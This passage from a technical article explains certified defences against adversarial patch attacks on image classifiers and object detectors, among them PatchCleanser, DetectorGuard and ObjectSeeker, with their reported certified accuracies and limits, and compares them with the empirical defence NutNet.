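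To certify the clean image, we run the classifier on ten masked versions of it, one for each single mask and one for each pair of masks. Suppose it predicts "stop" every time. The attacker then changes pixels 5 and 6, which mask B covers.

1. *PatchCleanser* runs the classifier under each mask. B gives "stop", whatever the patch looks like, so the four predictions can't all agree on a wrong label. If they do agree, the answer is "stop".
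2. If they disagree, *PatchCleanser* tests each minority prediction by keeping its mask and adding the others one at a time. Say A, C and D give "speed limit" and B gives "stop". With B in place the patch is hidden, so every added mask produces one of the ten versions that we already checked. All of them give "stop", and *PatchCleanser* returns it.
3. Say instead that A gives "yield" and the rest give "stop". Testing A includes the pair A and B, which hides the patch and gives "stop". This contradicts "yield", so *PatchCleanser* rejects it and returns the majority label, "stop".

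Every wrong minority label fails when B is added to its mask, and a correct label from B always passes. The defence therefore returns "stop" whatever values the two pixels take, and the same reasoning applies to the other ten positions. SAC's guarantee holds only if its segmenter has already found enough of the patch.

### How much of a test set gets a certificate?

The full version of *PatchCleanser* uses 36 masks in a 6 by 6 grid, which makes 666 single masks and pairs to check. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, it classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. It certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. This certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under any patch attack of that size.

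Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the object. On images 224 pixels wide, certified accuracy was 46.1% for a 64×64 patch and 20.5% for a 112×112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image. Splitting the patch also helps the attacker. In a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two covering 1% each. The defender has to choose the maximum size and number of patches in advance, and the proof does not cover attacks that exceed either limit.

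Running time is another constraint. The 36-mask version took about 0.67 seconds per image. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tries to save time by using a single round of masks that cover every possible patch position $k$ times. If the predictions disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly $k$ times. The paper reports up to 13.4 points more certified accuracy than *PatchCleanser*. However, the rule seems to have a gap, because an attacker who controls all the predictions made while the patch is visible could make a wrong label appear exactly $k$ times too. A single round of labels would not show which one to trust.

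Certified detection is easier than certified recovery. *Minority Reports* certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, though at a clean accuracy of about 84% it certified a similar share to *PatchCleanser*. An attacker can also trigger the alarm deliberately, leaving a car unable to read the sign. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) points out that some certified detectors guarantee an alarm only if the patch changes the prediction. If the model already misclassifies the clean image, an attacker can add a patch that preserves the wrong label, and an alarm is not guaranteed.

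### Why traffic signs are hard to certify

Zimmer and colleagues argued, without testing it, that *PatchCleanser* would struggle with traffic signs because a mask could hide the digits. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) has since confirmed this with two classifiers on 2,000 images of German signs, using a patch that covered 2.4% of the image. After normal training, *PatchCleanser* certified only 1.7% of images with one classifier and 4.8% with the other.

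On the smaller, 32-pixel-wide images, a 5×5 patch required 9×9 masks, more than three times its area. The error rate was about 3% with masks near the border, but 50% to 59% with each of the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate, because 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their digits. An alarm based on disagreement would also be useless with this classifier. The classifier was right on 97.9% of unmasked signs, so the worst central mask alone would cause false alarms on more than half of the clean signs.

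Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on clean signs with the defence in place fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The training used no attack images and taught the classifiers to recognise signs with parts missing, so it isn't specific to any particular kind of patch.

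### An alarm for objects without a box

Object detectors are harder to certify because one image can contain many objects, and the attacker may need to hide only one. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) adds a cruder model that estimates where objects are likely to be, without classifying them. If this model finds strong evidence of an object where the main detector has reported no box, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. If the main detector reports a box and the cruder model finds nothing, DetectorGuard keeps the box, so that the cruder model's many misses don't harm ordinary detection.

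The proof depends on the cruder model computing each local feature from only 33×33 pixels, so a small patch can affect only a few features. For example, a 32×32 patch on a 416×416 image affects at most about 8×8 of the 48×48 features. The model also sets negative evidence to zero, so the most an attacker can do to hide an object is erase the evidence from the affected features. Xiang and Mittal certify an object by erasing that evidence for every patch position and checking that enough remains to trigger an alarm. An attacker can still remove the bounding box from a certified object, but doing so triggers the alarm.

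With YOLOv4 on the VOC photographs, DetectorGuard certified 24.6% of objects when the patch was far away, 18.6% when it was close and 7.5% when it was on the object. On the KITTI driving images, it certified 2.1% when the patch was on the object. It raised false alarms on 0.9% to 4.0% of clean images, depending on the dataset and the main detector. On KITTI with YOLOv4 the rate was 1.7%, or about one false alarm every two seconds at 30 frames per second. The extra model roughly doubles the computing work, though it can run in parallel with the main detector.

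The guarantee covers only hiding attacks. An attack that makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but leaves a box around it, does not trigger DetectorGuard's alarm.

### Covering half of the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) restores the missing box instead of raising an alarm. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary object detector on the other, then swaps sides, which makes 120 masked images. If a patch hangs on a wall to the left of a pedestrian, blacking out everything to the left of a vertical line between them removes the patch and keeps the pedestrian, so the attacker cannot influence any box the detector finds in that masked image.

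This produces many duplicate boxes, and an attacker might try to get the useful one deleted as a duplicate. ObjectSeeker therefore drops a box from a masked image only if a box from the full image covers more than 60% of it. Suppose an object fills 10,000 pixels and a safe box covers 5,000 of them. Any box that replaces the safe one must cover more than 3,000 of those pixels, so the output still includes at least 30% of the object. ObjectSeeker merges the remaining boxes, which can only enlarge the area they cover.

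Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences using the same object detector and a square patch covering 1% of the image. The table gives the share of objects certified, ignoring class labels. "Far" means a gap of more than a tenth of the image's width and height.

| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 61.9% | 13.7% | 44.6% |
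| Close to the object | 25.1% | 49.8% | 8.0% | 31.8% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 21.5% | 3.0% | 18.1% |

These shares count an object as safe if the final box overlaps any part of it. Requiring the box to cover more of the object lowers the share sharply when the patch is on the object. ObjectSeeker can also guarantee the label, but the share then falls from 21.5% to 18.0%.

The masks do not depend on the patch's size or shape, so an operator needn't guess either before using ObjectSeeker. The certificate still depends on both, because no proof can cover a patch of unlimited size. Defending against two patches requires pairs of masks, which makes the method much slower. In a test on 200 images with two patches of 0.5% each, the share certified with a patch on the object was just 5.1%. Xiang and colleagues could check only a sample of the possible patch positions.

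ObjectSeeker has no false alarms because it never raises an alarm, and it lowers average precision on clean images by only about one point. Processing 120 extra images takes a lot of computation, but ObjectSeeker reached 25 frames per second with eight graphics cards and other optimisations. The guarantee doesn't cover patches that make the detector report objects that aren't there.

### Perturbations that no mask can remove

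If a pattern covers most of an object, as adversarial clothes and the infrared projections do, no mask can hide it and leave enough of the object to recognise. A better proof technique can't remove this limit altogether, because an attacker who may change every pixel of a stop sign can turn it into a perfect picture of a speed limit sign, leaving no evidence of the original in the image.

Several separate patches cause a similar problem, even if each is fairly small. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two recent certified defences could not certify any 224×224 image against two 48×48-pixel patches, which together cover about 9% of the picture.

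The proofs also assume that every pixel outside the patch stays unchanged. A bright projection that changes the camera's exposure would break this assumption, and so could image compression that spreads a patch's effect to neighbouring pixels.

Zhou and colleagues identify another limit that matters once a system is in use. Researchers certify clean test images whose labels they know, but a camera may photograph a sign that already has a patch on it. Suppose the patch makes the classifier read a stop sign as "speed limit". When a mask covers the patch, the classifier predicts "stop", so the predictions disagree and the image fails the certification check. *PatchCleanser* may still return the right label, but the operator can't confirm from this image that the label is guaranteed.

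MRCert can certify some of these images by combining up to four masks, if the input contains at most one patch. It certified the correct label for 35.1% of the patched ImageNet images that the undefended classifier got wrong when the patches were 16 pixels wide, and 24.8% when they were 32 pixels wide. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

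### A proof or a higher score

Zheng and colleagues compared certified and empirical defences under the noisy T-SEA attack. The table gives average precision for people on YOLOv3:

| Defence | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.50 | 68.32 |
| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.16 | 68.91 |
| NutNet (empirical) | 87.42 | 84.04 |

NutNet is clearly better against these patches. DetectorGuard's score is harder to interpret because DetectorGuard raises alarms and doesn't restore boxes. Zheng and colleagues presumably counted an alarm as some kind of detection.

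All of these scores, including those for the certified defences, were measured against one attack. ObjectSeeker's 69.16 is not a guaranteed score, and the patches in this test are on the people, where its certificates cover the fewest objects. NutNet's 87.42 measures its performance against T-SEA patches designed without accounting for NutNet, and sets no lower limit on its performance against a different patch.

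The traffic-sign experiment gives both empirical and certified accuracy for the same images. With the better classifier, *PatchCleanser* got 85.7% of signs right under an attack aimed at the undefended model, and certified 60.0%. Its accuracy on those signs under the strongest possible single patch within the size limit must therefore lie between 60.0% and 85.7%. An empirical defence has only the upper figure, so its accuracy under the strongest patch could be as low as zero.

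The signs without a certificate aren't necessarily vulnerable, since a check can fail even if no working attack exists. Someone choosing a defence against patches already in circulation would reasonably prefer NutNet's higher score. A certificate is more useful to someone who expects attackers to adapt, provided that the attackers can use only small patches and enough images can be certified.
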